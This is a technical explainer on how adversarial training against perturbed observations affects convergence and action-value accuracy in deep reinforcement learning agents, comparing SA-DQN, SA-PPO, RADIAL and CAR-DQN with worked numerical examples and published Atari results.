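# How adversarial training affects convergence in deep reinforcement learning

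## What adversarial training adds to reinforcement learning, and what "slower" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, so that it can work from raw inputs such as video frames or joint angles. A well-known weakness of these networks is that a change to the input that a person would hardly notice can change the agent's decision. Adversarial training is meant to remove this weakness during learning, either by showing the agent altered inputs or by penalising its sensitivity to them. Several research groups have reported slower learning or a lower final score as a result. It is less clear what causes these effects, and whether adding the robustness later in training would avoid them.

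### Values, policies and updates

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, described in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024). At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

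In a made-up example, a robot is at a fork in a corridor. Turning left earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Turning right earns nothing and leads to a second corridor, where driving on earns 2 and ends the run. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, turning right is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, compared with 1 for turning left.

Those two numbers are action values. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The greedy action is the one with the highest estimated value, and a greedy policy always takes it. Under the true values at the fork, going right is the best action and going left is suboptimal. The action gap, which is the difference between the two highest values, is 0.8.

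The robot has to discover these values. Q-learning, the classic method, does so with a temporal-difference update, which moves an old estimate part of the way towards a newer one built from the reward just received:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the robot already has the correct values for turning left (1) and for driving on (2), but estimates turning right at 0.5. Its greedy action is then left, which is wrong. One update with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 1.8, which gives 0.63. After five such updates the estimate passes 1 and the greedy action changes to right. The robot only gets these updates if it sometimes tries the action it ranks second, which is why learning agents sometimes act randomly. A deep Q-network (DQN) works the same way, but it replaces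 the table of values with a neural network and the direct correction with gradient descent on the temporal-difference error.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, without the ranking. If the robot turns right with probability $p$, its expected return is $1 + 0.8p$, so gradient ascent increases $p$. When $p$ is a logistic function of one parameter, the gradient with respect to that parameter is $0.8\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.2 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.008 at $p = 0.01$. A robot that almost always turns left therefore learns very slowly, even without an adversary. A policy at which the gradient is exactly zero is called a first-order stationary policy, and gradient ascent stops there even if the policy is poor.

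### Attacks on what the agent observes

Now suppose the robot uses a sensor to find the fork, and its network estimates a value of 1.05 for turning right and 1.00 for turning left. Shifting the sensor reading by 0.01 lowers the first estimate by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04. This change in the observation makes the robot turn left, even though the fork's position and the rewards are the same.

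An attacker who knows the network can look for such shifts by following the gradient of its output with respect to its input, in one step or many. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a ten-step attack of this kind lowered a DQN agent's score on the Atari game Pong from a perfect +21 to −21, the worst possible. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, a single level of brightness.

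The same paper introduced the formal model that most later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a set $B(s)$ of permitted false observations for each state and an adversary $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from that set. The set is usually a perturbation ball containing every observation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s))$, while the environment computes the reward and the next state from the true $s$. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. Attacks on the environment itself, by contrast, change what actually happens next, for example by altering friction or mass.

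For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\,]$$

The false observation $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right values. They also showed that finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary decision problem, in which the "actions" are false observations and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An experimenter can therefore train an adversary by reinforcement learning too, though this requires more experience.

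Their three-state example shows how far the two kinds of value can diverge. In the first state the agent earns 1 by moving on, and in the other two it earns 1 by staying put. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best ordinary policy earns a reward at every step and is worth 100. An adversary that may show any state in place of any other reduces it to 0: it makes the first state look like the second, and the second and third look like the first, so that the agent always does the wrong thing. A policy that tosses a coin everywhere is worth 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations. (Whether a best policy under attack exists at all depends on how one defines the permitted perturbations.)

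The model is still in use. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) applies it to evaluating policies rather than training them. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends it to agents with memory, which may get more reward than memoryless ones by detecting patterns in the false observations. Most work on adversarial training keeps to memoryless agents.

Natural return is the reward a policy collects when nobody interferes with its observations, and robust return is the reward it collects under a stated attack. Robust return depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, to train an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its natural return was about 3,168. Random noise within the perturbation ball reduced that to 2,915, and the strongest of five attacks reduced it to 734.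 *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the term "robustness gap" for the difference between the ordinary value and the value under the best possible adversary. Experiments can only give a lower bound on that gap, because an untested attack may be stronger.

### What the training adds

The simplest kind of adversarial training feeds attacked observations to an otherwise unchanged algorithm. It did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests: a DQN agent that trained on Pong with attacks on half of its frames had a natural return of only 10.1 and still scored −21 under attack. Their alternative, now common, leaves the experience alone and adds a second term to the training objective:

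$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \kappa \times \text{adversarial loss}$$

The adversarial loss is large when some observation in the perturbation ball would change the agent's decision, or come close to changing it. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much this loss counts relative to the task loss. Joint training optimises both losses at once. Robust fine-tuning starts with standard training, which uses only the task loss, and adds the adversarial loss once the policy is competent. Another approach alternates between training the agent and training an adversary.

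### Four ways to be slow

"Slower convergence" can mean that the agent needs more environment steps to reach a given return. This matters when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) write that training an agent and an adversary in turn effectively doubles the experience required, since each must learn from its own interactions. An adversarial loss computed on stored observations avoids this increase because it has no adversary to train. Smoothing a policy can even improve sample efficiency, as did an earlier smoothness penalty for continuous control cited in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023).

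"Slower" can also mean needing more gradient updates, which are counted separately from environment steps. In Zhang and colleagues' PPO runs, the agent collects 2,048 steps and then goes over them ten times in batches of 64, which makes 320 policy updates. Doubling the number of passes would double the updates without adding environment steps. Theorists usually count updates. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on the average squared gradient under adversarial training. Apart from an error due to imperfect adversaries, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ updates, the same rate as for standard training. But because this is only an upper bound and its constants can differ, two methods with the same rate may still need very different numbers of updates. In *Observational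 Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) object that robust versions of policy-gradient algorithms usually lose the convergence guarantees of the originals, but an algorithm can still learn quickly without a guarantee.

Each update may also take more computation, because the adversarial loss requires either a search for the worst observation in the ball or a mathematical bound on it. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 6 million frames on one graphics card, which took roughly 15 hours with standard DQN, 40 with the gradient search, and 50 with the bound. A plot of return against frames would not show this extra training time.

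Finally, the agent may level off at a lower return, which can be mistaken for slower learning. Li and colleagues compared standard and adversarial policy optimisation on four simulated robots and found final natural returns 32% to 72% lower with the adversary. Final scores alone don't show whether an agent has stopped improving or is still climbing. Li and colleagues think it more likely that the agents had stopped, arguing that their adversary creates extra stationary policies where learning gets stuck.

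Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, ran into the same ambiguity on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. They let a DQN agent converge, then began attacking its observations while training continued. With attacks on 20% or 40% of observations, the agent soon recovered its score. At 80% and 100%, it did not recover in the time they observed. This fits their analysis that attacks on more than half of the observations should be harmful, but a longer run might have ended differently.

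The following learning curves are invented. In this example, joint training makes twice as many updates per environment step as standard training, and each update takes 1.5 times as long.

| Environment steps (millions) | Natural return, standard | Natural return, joint | Updates (thousands), standard / joint | Hours, standard / joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 100 / 200 | 1 / 3 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 200 / 400 | 2 / 6 |
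| 3 | 75 | 60 | 300 / 600 | 3 / 9 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 400 / 800 | 4 / 12 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 500 / 1,000 | 5 / 15 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 600 / 1,200 | 6 / 18 |

Both runs reach a return of 55 after 2 million steps, so they are equally fast measured by experience. Joint training is half as fast measured by updates and a third as fast measured by wall-clock time. It never reaches a return of 75, and calling it "slow" to reach that target would be misleading because more time would not help. Its curve flattens sooner, at 3 million steps rather than 5 million. An experimenter who gave both runs six hours would see returns of 100 and 55, with joint training still improving, and might wrongly expect it to catch up.

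Whether adversarial training is slower depends as much on which return is measured as on how time is measured. Li and colleagues tested standard and adversarial training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Under the worst of their attacks, the return was −3,107 with standard training and 1,648 with adversarial training, so only adversarial training would meet a target of 1,000 under attack.

### The proposed chain of effects

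One explanation for the slowdown consists of four claims, which researchers have mostly tested separately. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that the adversarial loss distorts the values of suboptimal actions, so that they no longer match the return those actions would bring. The same loss favours whichever action the network currently ranks first, even when that action is wrong. Since an agent improves by replacing wrong greedy actions with better ones, joint training slows down or stalls. It may therefore be better to let the policy converge on the task first and add robustness afterwards.

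## How the adversarial losses are built and which way they push

The formula of an adversarial loss determines whether it can have the effects that Korkmaz describes. SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN are methods for making a deep Q-network robust, and SA-PPO does the same for a policy trained with PPO. All four penalise how a network's outputs react when an adversary perturbs one state at a time. None optimises the full max-min objective that Li and colleagues analysed, in which the adversary minimises the return of the whole run.

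One invented state is enough to compare them. It has three actions, and some observation in the perturbation ball reverses the order of A and B:

| Action | Value at the true observation | Value at the perturbed observation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Below, a loss "raises" an output if increasing that output would reduce the loss. Training changes outputs only through the network's weights, most of which the outputs share, so an action's output can change even if the loss doesn't include that action.

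### SA-DQN: a hinge on the top-ranked action

Zhang and colleagues started from a bound that they proved for any fixed policy. Under the strongest adversary, the policy's value falls by at most $\alpha D$. Here $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true observation and at a permitted false one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The constant is

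$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no two returns can then differ by more than 200. So the bound gives a reason to keep action probabilities stable, but it is much too loose to predict a score. It also covers only the damage done by the attack. A policy that takes the same bad action everywhere has $D = 0$.

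For a greedy policy, the distance is 1 if the perturbation changes the top action and 0 if it doesn't. Gradient descent cannot use a jump like that, so SA-DQN works with the values behind it:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} \big[ Q_\theta(\hat s, a) - Q_\theta(\hat s, a^*(s)) \big],\; -c \Big\}$$

The action $a^*(s)$ is the one that the current network ranks first at the true observation, and $c$ is a small positive constant.

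At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and computes the usual temporal-difference error for the action taken in each one. It then looks up $a^*$ for each state, searches the ball for the observation where another action's value is highest relative to that of $a^*$, and adds the resulting hinge terms, multiplied by $\kappa$, to the task loss. The reward enters only the task loss, so the hinge terms don't depend on whether $a^*$ is a good action.

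In the example, $a^*$ is A. The highest-valued other action at the perturbed observation is B, so the term is $0.95 - 0.85 = 0.10$. Its derivative is −1 with respect to A's value at that observation, +1 with respect to B's and 0 with respect to C's, so the update raises A's value, lowers B's and does not push C's in either direction. These derivatives are the same whether B leads by 0.10 or by 10.

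The push continues after A again has the highest value, until A's value exceeds every other action's by at least $c$ at the worst observation in the ball. The term then stays at $-c$ and its gradient is zero. Without this cap, the loss would widen the gap indefinitely. The hinge still conflicts with accurate values when the two best actions truly differ by less than $c$, because the ball includes the true observation and the hinge requires a gap of at least $c$ there too. If $c = 0.1$ and the two best actions are really worth 1.00 and 0.95, no network with accurate values can minimize the hinge.

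Even where the true gap is wide enough, the network can satisfy the loss in more than one way. Suppose again that $c = 0.1$. The network could become less sensitive, so that the perturbation shifts A and B by 0.05 instead of 0.15. The true-observation values would stay at 1.00 and 0.80, and the perturbed values would become 0.95 and 0.85. Or the network could stay just as sensitive and change its estimates at the true observation to 1.10 and 0.70, which gives the same perturbed values. The hinge is −0.10 in both cases. Only the task loss distinguishes accurate estimates from stretched ones, and it corrects an action's value only on transitions in which the agent took that action.

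Zhang and colleagues chose the weight $\kappa$ from three small values, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Their task loss is a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For small errors its gradient equals the error, so at $\kappa = 0.01$ an active hinge gives an output about the same size gradient as a temporal-difference error of 0.01. Most errors early in training are far larger than that. But the hinge acts on A and its closest rival in every sampled state where the margin is too small, even if the agent has hardly ever tried the rival there.

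### Searching the ball or bounding it

The formula requires the worst observation in the ball, but finding it exactly for a neural network takes too much computation. One solution is projected gradient descent (PGD), the same gradient search the attacker uses. It moves the observation step by step in the direction that most helps the rival action, and puts it back inside the ball whenever it leaves. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. The search may miss the worst observation, so the loss it returns is a lower bound on the true one. Training can reduce that lower bound while a worse observation remains elsewhere in the ball.

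The alternative is to compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. If a unit subtracts one input from another and each is uncertain by 0.1, its output is uncertain by 0.2. The final limits hold for every observation in the ball, and computing them takes only a few forward passes. They are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can tighten them by making the network less sensitive to its input.

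Interval bounds can be very loose because they ignore how quantities vary together. Suppose action A's value is $x$ and action B's is $x - 0.1$, with $x$ anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15. A's value is always 0.1 higher, yet the two separate intervals overlap. SA-DQN reduces this problem by bounding the difference between two actions' values rather than each value separately, and it combines intervals with a tighter relaxation that takes more computation. The method's public code, *SA DQN*, also includes plain intervals as a faster option, with a warning that they will probably need more training frames because they are less stable.

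The choice between searching and bounding can matter as much as the loss itself. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested SA-DQN agents trained each way on Pong. Under attacks of 1/255 per pixel, both scored a perfect 21. Under attacks three times as large, the agent trained with gradient search fell to −19.4, while the one trained with bounds still scored 21.

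### SA-PPO: keeping two distributions together

A PPO policy is a probability distribution over actions, so it may have no single top action to protect. SA-PPO penalises the change in the whole distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,\hat s)\big)$$

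The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. It also limits the total variation distance in Zhang and colleagues' bound, because that distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$.

In robot control, the policy usually draws each action from a normal distribution around a mean $\mu(s)$ that the network computes. If the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state, the divergence becomes a scaled squared distance between the means:

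$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Suppose a perturbation moves the mean torque of one motor from 0.5 to 0.7. The penalty is 0.5 if the policy's standard deviation is 0.2, but 2 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Policies often become less random as they learn, and the same shift in the mean then produces a larger penalty.

The KL term pushes in a different direction from the hinge. It draws the two means together, whatever their values. As the formula stands, both means depend on the trained weights, so the gradient moves the torque at the true observation towards 0.7 and the torque at the false observation towards 0.5. The push weakens as the means approach each other, but there is no margin beyond which it stops.

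The three-action state can be treated the same way if a softmax turns its values into probabilities. SA-PPO does not use action values like this, so the conversion is only for comparison. The resulting probabilities of A, B and C are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 at the true observation, and 0.38, 0.42 and 0.21 at the perturbed one. The KL divergence is about 0.009. At the perturbed observation, the gradient acts on all three actions, raising A with a strength of 0.064 and lowering B with 0.055 and C with 0.009. At the true observation, it lowers A and raises B and C. Making the policy less decisive can also reduce the KL penalty, whereas the hinge can only strengthen A's lead.

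The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so its gradient there is also zero and an ordinary gradient search starting there doesn't move. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and use ten steps. They also tried upper bounds.

### RADIAL: overlap weighted by what a mistake would cost

RADIAL, a method from 2021, starts from interval bounds. For every action $y$ it computes a lower limit $\underline{Q}(s,y)$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}(s,y)$ on the action's value over the whole ball. It then compares the action $a$ that the agent took with each of the others:

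$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_y d_y \cdot \max\big\{0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac12 d_y\big\}, \qquad d_y = \max\{0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\}$$

The factor $d_y$ is the network's estimate of how much worse $y$ is than $a$ at the true observation. The other factor, the overlap, is how far the best case for $y$ exceeds the worst case for $a$, plus a margin of $d_y/2$.

Suppose actions A, B and C have values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, each with bounds of plus or minus 0.15, and the agent took A. The overlap for another action is its upper limit minus A's lower limit, plus half the difference between their values. For B this is $0.95 - 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.20$. For C it is $0.35 - 0.85 + 0.40 = -0.10$, which the formula sets to 0. The loss multiplies B's overlap by its difference in value from A, giving $0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.04$. Gradient descent on this loss raises A's lower limit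 and lowers B's upper limit, each with a strength of 0.2, while C contributes no gradient.

This calculation treats $d_y$ as a constant weight, and the method depends on that. If the gradient also passed through the weight, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving A and B the same value.

C is left out of the loss only because its bounds are narrow. When all actions have bounds of plus or minus $r$, the overlap with action $y$ is $2r - \tfrac12 d_y$, so there is no overlap if $r$ is at most a quarter of the difference $d_y$. That limit is 0.05 for B and 0.20 for C. If $r$ rose to 0.25, C would enter the loss with a weight of 0.8, four times B's, but SA-DQN's hinge would still act only on A and its closest rival.

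The effect of the weighting is clearest when two actions have nearly equal values. Suppose B's value at the true observation were 0.99 instead of 0.80, with the same bounds. A perturbation could easily reverse the order of the two actions, but by the network's estimate, choosing B would lower the value by only 0.01. The RADIAL loss would be about 0.003 and would push on each bound with a strength of 0.01. SA-DQN's hinge loss would be 0.29 and would push with a strength of 1.

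RADIAL starts from the action taken, so if the agent was exploring and took B, $d_y$ is zero for A and the loss does not push B above A. The loss would protect B only against C, and in this example that term is also zero. SA-DQN's hinge, by contrast, protects A in this state whichever action the agent took.

### CAR-DQN: the worst temporal-difference error in the ball

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives robustness from accurate Q-values rather than stable decisions. It proves that the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, assuming that every observation a permitted perturbation can produce has the same best action as the true state. This raises the question of why a standard DQN, which aims for that same policy, is so easy to fool.

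They argue that standard training minimises an average error, which can be small even if the value function has narrow spikes where it is badly wrong. An attacker needs only one such spike inside the ball of allowed perturbations. They constructed a decision problem in which the average error can be arbitrarily small while almost every state has a spike nearby. In that problem, a small maximum error rules this out, except close to the boundaries where the best action really does change.

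Computing the maximum over all states is impossible, so CAR-DQN works with batches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} \Big|\, r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s'_i, a') - Q_\theta(\hat s, a_i) \Big|$$

This is the temporal-difference error of standard DQN, with the prediction taken at the worst observation in the ball. The target, everything before the last minus sign, comes from the unperturbed transition. ($Q_{\bar\theta}$ is the target network, a copy that the algorithm updates only occasionally.) The method has no second loss to balance against this one. If the ball shrinks to a point, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning with unequal weights on the transitions.

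The weights $\alpha_i$ are proportional to $e^{\delta_i/\lambda}$, where $\delta_i$ is the worst error for transition $i$. If a batch has two transitions with errors of 0.15 and 0.55, their weights are 0.40 and 0.60 at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ the transition with the larger error gets 98% of the weight. At $\lambda = 0$ the loss uses only the worst transition in the batch, and as $\lambda$ grows the loss approaches a plain average.

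Li and colleagues tested these choices on the Atari game RoadRunner. Under attack, training on the ordinary average error gave a return of 0. Taking the worst observation in each ball but averaging equally over the batch gave 36,760. Weighting the batch at $\lambda = 1$ raised that to 48,230, while using only the worst transition gave 24,540. Most of the robustness in this game thus came from the search within the ball, and the weighting added a smaller gain.

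In the three-action state, whether the loss raises or lowers a prediction depends on the agent's action and the resulting target. If the agent took A and the target is 1.00, the prediction of 0.85 at the perturbed observation is 0.15 too low, and the loss raises it. If it took B and the target is 0.80, the prediction of 0.95 is too high, and the loss lowers it. If B turns out better than expected and the target is 1.20, the error is 0.40 at the true observation and 0.25 at the perturbed one. The loss then uses the larger error, or a still larger one elsewhere in the ball, and raises the prediction for B.

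The loss applies the true observation's target to every other observation in the ball. This is an approximation, because the environment never shows what would have happened if the false observation had been the true state. Suppose two real sensor readings are close enough to be in each other's balls, and action A is worth 1.0 at one and 0.9 at the other. The loss trains the output at each reading towards both values, and the best compromise, 0.95, is off by 0.05 at each. Li and colleagues proved that if the environment is smooth, the gap between this loss and the intended one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. They also warn that minimising this loss too far can make the intended one rise.

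The 2025 follow-up by Li and colleagues applies the same idea to PPO. PPO multiplies the probability ratio between the new and old policy by the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. CAR-PPO computes the new probability at the worst observation in the ball. Suppose an action with an advantage of +2 had probability 0.50 under the old policy and now has 0.45 at the worst observation. The ratio is 0.9, so the term falls from 2 to 1.8, and the gradient raises the action's probability at that observation. If the advantage is negative, the worst observation is the one where the action's probability is highest, and the gradient lowers that probability. SA-PPO's KL term does not include the advantage, so it does not distinguish between these two cases.

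### Three cases for action B

The value-based losses differ most clearly in how they directly affect B. In each case below, A's estimate is 1.00 and all bounds are plus or minus 0.15.

| B's estimate and its target | SA-DQN's hinge | RADIAL's loss, if the agent took A | CAR-DQN's loss, if the agent took B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80; target 0.80 | lowers B, strength 1 | lowers B, strength 0.2 | pulls B towards 0.80 |
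| 0.99; target 0.99 | lowers B, strength 1 | lowers B, strength 0.01 | pulls B towards 0.99 |
| 0.80; target 1.20 | lowers B, strength 1 | lowers B, strength 0.2 | pulls B towards 1.20 |

(The strengths are for the adversarial loss before it is weighted in the total loss.) In the last row, the network ranks A above B only because it underestimates B. The hinge pushes B's value further from its true value, and so does RADIAL's loss, though less strongly and only when the agent took A. Both methods rely on their separate task loss to push the other way. CAR-DQN includes the reward in the adversarial calculation itself, so the correction and the robustness term act in the same direction. However, the target depends on the network's estimate for the next state, which may be wrong, and if the agent never tries B, CAR-DQN does not directly correct B's value.

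Li and colleagues think this conflict can lower an agent's natural return. In their 2024 experiments, the natural return of SA-DQN on the game BankHeist and of RADIAL on RoadRunner tended to fall during robust training, while CAR-DQN's did not. They attribute the declines to robustness objectives that diverge from the task loss and so teach suboptimal actions. But they compared complete algorithms that also differed in their bounds and settings, and those differences could also explain the declines. CAR-DQN was also not the most robust in every test. In the 2025 results for RoadRunner, under attacks three times the size used in training, its return was 28,588, compared with 42,162 for RADIAL.

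## What happens to the values of suboptimal actions

SA-DQN's hinge and RADIAL's loss can both lower an action's estimated value without any evidence that the action is bad. The resulting damage is hard to judge from an agent's score, because a greedy agent's score depends only on which action its network ranks first in each state. To check how the network ranks the other actions, an experimenter has to make the agent take actions it would not choose.

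### Forcing the agent to take lower-ranked actions

Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions*, did this with two agents on Atari games. The first used double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimated values. The second used the same algorithm with Zhang and colleagues' hinge added. In a chosen share of the states in each episode, Korkmaz made the agent take the action that its own network ranked second, and left it to play normally in the others. The result is a performance drop:

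$$P = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{normal}} - \text{Score}_{\text{forced}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{normal}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}$$

If an agent normally scores 1,000 in a game with a minimum score of 0, but scores 600 with the forced actions, its drop is 0.4. Dividing by the agent's own normal score makes the drops of strong and weak agents comparable.

The test relies on the definition of an action's value as the return from taking that action once and acting greedily afterwards. If a network ranks its actions correctly, forcing the second-ranked action should lower the score or leave it unchanged, and forcing each action further down the ranking should lower the score at least as much as forcing the one above it.

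Over ten episodes per setting, the adversarially trained agent's score fell more than the standard agent's when each was forced to take its second-ranked action. In the game BankHeist, the standard agent's drop stayed below about 0.55 even when it was forced to do this in a large share of states. Korkmaz concluded that standard training estimates the values of suboptimal actions better, and proposed that adversarial training prioritizes keeping the top-ranked action in place over getting the values right. Korkmaz suspected that this could also make the values too high, but did not measure them in 2021.

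In the 2026 paper, Korkmaz added the overestimation measurements, a second test and two more training methods, RADIAL and CAR-DQN (which Korkmaz calls "Optimal Robust Policy"). The new test forces the agent to take its worst-ranked action instead of its second-ranked one. The share of states with a forced action, $\Omega$, runs from 0 to 1, and the area under the curve of the drop in score against $\Omega$ is the average drop over all shares. If the drop grew linearly from zero at $\Omega = 0$ to the whole score at $\Omega = 1$, the area would be 0.5.

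| Game | Second-ranked action, adversarial | Second-ranked action, standard | Worst-ranked action, adversarial | Worst-ranked action, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.241 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the adversarially trained agents lost more than the standard ones when forced to take their second-ranked action, and less when forced to take their worst-ranked action. The differences range from just under 0.05 to 0.258, with the largest for the second-ranked action in BankHeist. The standard errors are at most 0.015, except for 0.04 on the standard agent's loss of 0.191 in BankHeist, so none of the differences looks like noise between episodes.

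Korkmaz found the same pattern with CAR-DQN. For RADIAL, the *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for the second-ranked action in BankHeist and RoadRunner, and for the worst-ranked action only in RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent's performance fell far more than the standard agent's when the agents were forced to take their second-ranked action, but less when they were forced to take their worst-ranked action.

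CAR-DQN has no hinge, so if its values for suboptimal actions are also out of order, the hinge cannot be the only cause. Another possible cause is that all these methods make a network less sensitive to its input, which could blur real differences between nearby states. Korkmaz's experiments don't separate this effect from that of the hinge.

### Different agents face different choices

Korkmaz treats a larger drop in performance when an agent takes its second-ranked action as a sign of less accurate values. But two agents that play the same game differently visit different states, and the true loss in return from a second-best action may differ between those states.

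Suppose that a standard agent's three actions have true values of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.30 in the states it visits, and that an adversarially trained agent's actions have true values of 1.00, 0.60 and 0.50 in the states it visits. Forcing the second-ranked action reduces the value by 0.05 for the standard agent and 0.40 for the adversarially trained agent. Forcing the worst-ranked action reduces it by 0.70 and 0.50, respectively. Both of Korkmaz's differences between the agents can therefore appear even if both networks estimate every action's value perfectly.

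Comparing the two actions within one agent avoids this problem, since the normal score and style of play are then the same. If the ranking is correct, taking the worst-ranked action should lower the score at least as much as taking the second-ranked one. This holds for the standard agents, although their areas in Freeway, 0.311 and 0.302, are too close to tell apart. In every game, the adversarially trained agents lost less score by taking the action their networks ranked last than by taking the one ranked second. The respective areas were 0.311 and 0.449 in BankHeist, 0.345 and 0.414 in RoadRunner, and 0.241 and 0.351 in Freeway. This reversal is much stronger evidence of misordered values than the differences between agents.

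The test relies on action values, which assume one deviation followed by greedy play, but it forces many deviations in the same episode. For example, a robot might be able to drive to its goal, wait for a moment, or take a long detour. Waiting once delays the robot less than a detour, so accurate values rank driving first, waiting second and the detour last. But a robot that must wait at every step never arrives, while one that must take every detour arrives late. At $\Omega = 1$, forcing the worst-ranked action would therefore lower the return less than forcing the second-ranked one, even though all the values are correct.

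Two facts count against this as a full explanation. In one comparison that Korkmaz plots separately, forcing the worst-ranked action reduces performance less at every share of forced states, including small shares where deviations are rare. The standard agents also went through the same procedure without showing the reversal. Forcing a single action per episode, which Korkmaz describes as the natural form of the test, would settle the question more directly, though one action may change an Atari score too little to measure without very many episodes.

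It is also unclear how much the results would change if the same methods trained new agents. Averaging over episodes measures the variation in one agent's play, not the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each of PPO and SA-PPO in each environment, because separate PPO runs can perform very differently. It is reassuring that Korkmaz found the same reversal in all three games, since a single unlucky run would not produce it three times.

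### Random values or a systematic error

The measurements do not fit Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarial training assigns random values to the actions an agent does not take. If a network ordered its suboptimal actions at random, the second-ranked and worst-ranked actions would reduce performance equally on average. In BankHeist, the second-ranked action reduces performance more than the worst-ranked one, and their areas differ by 0.138, about ten times the combined standard error. Either the values have a systematic error or the repeated deviations account for part of this reversal.

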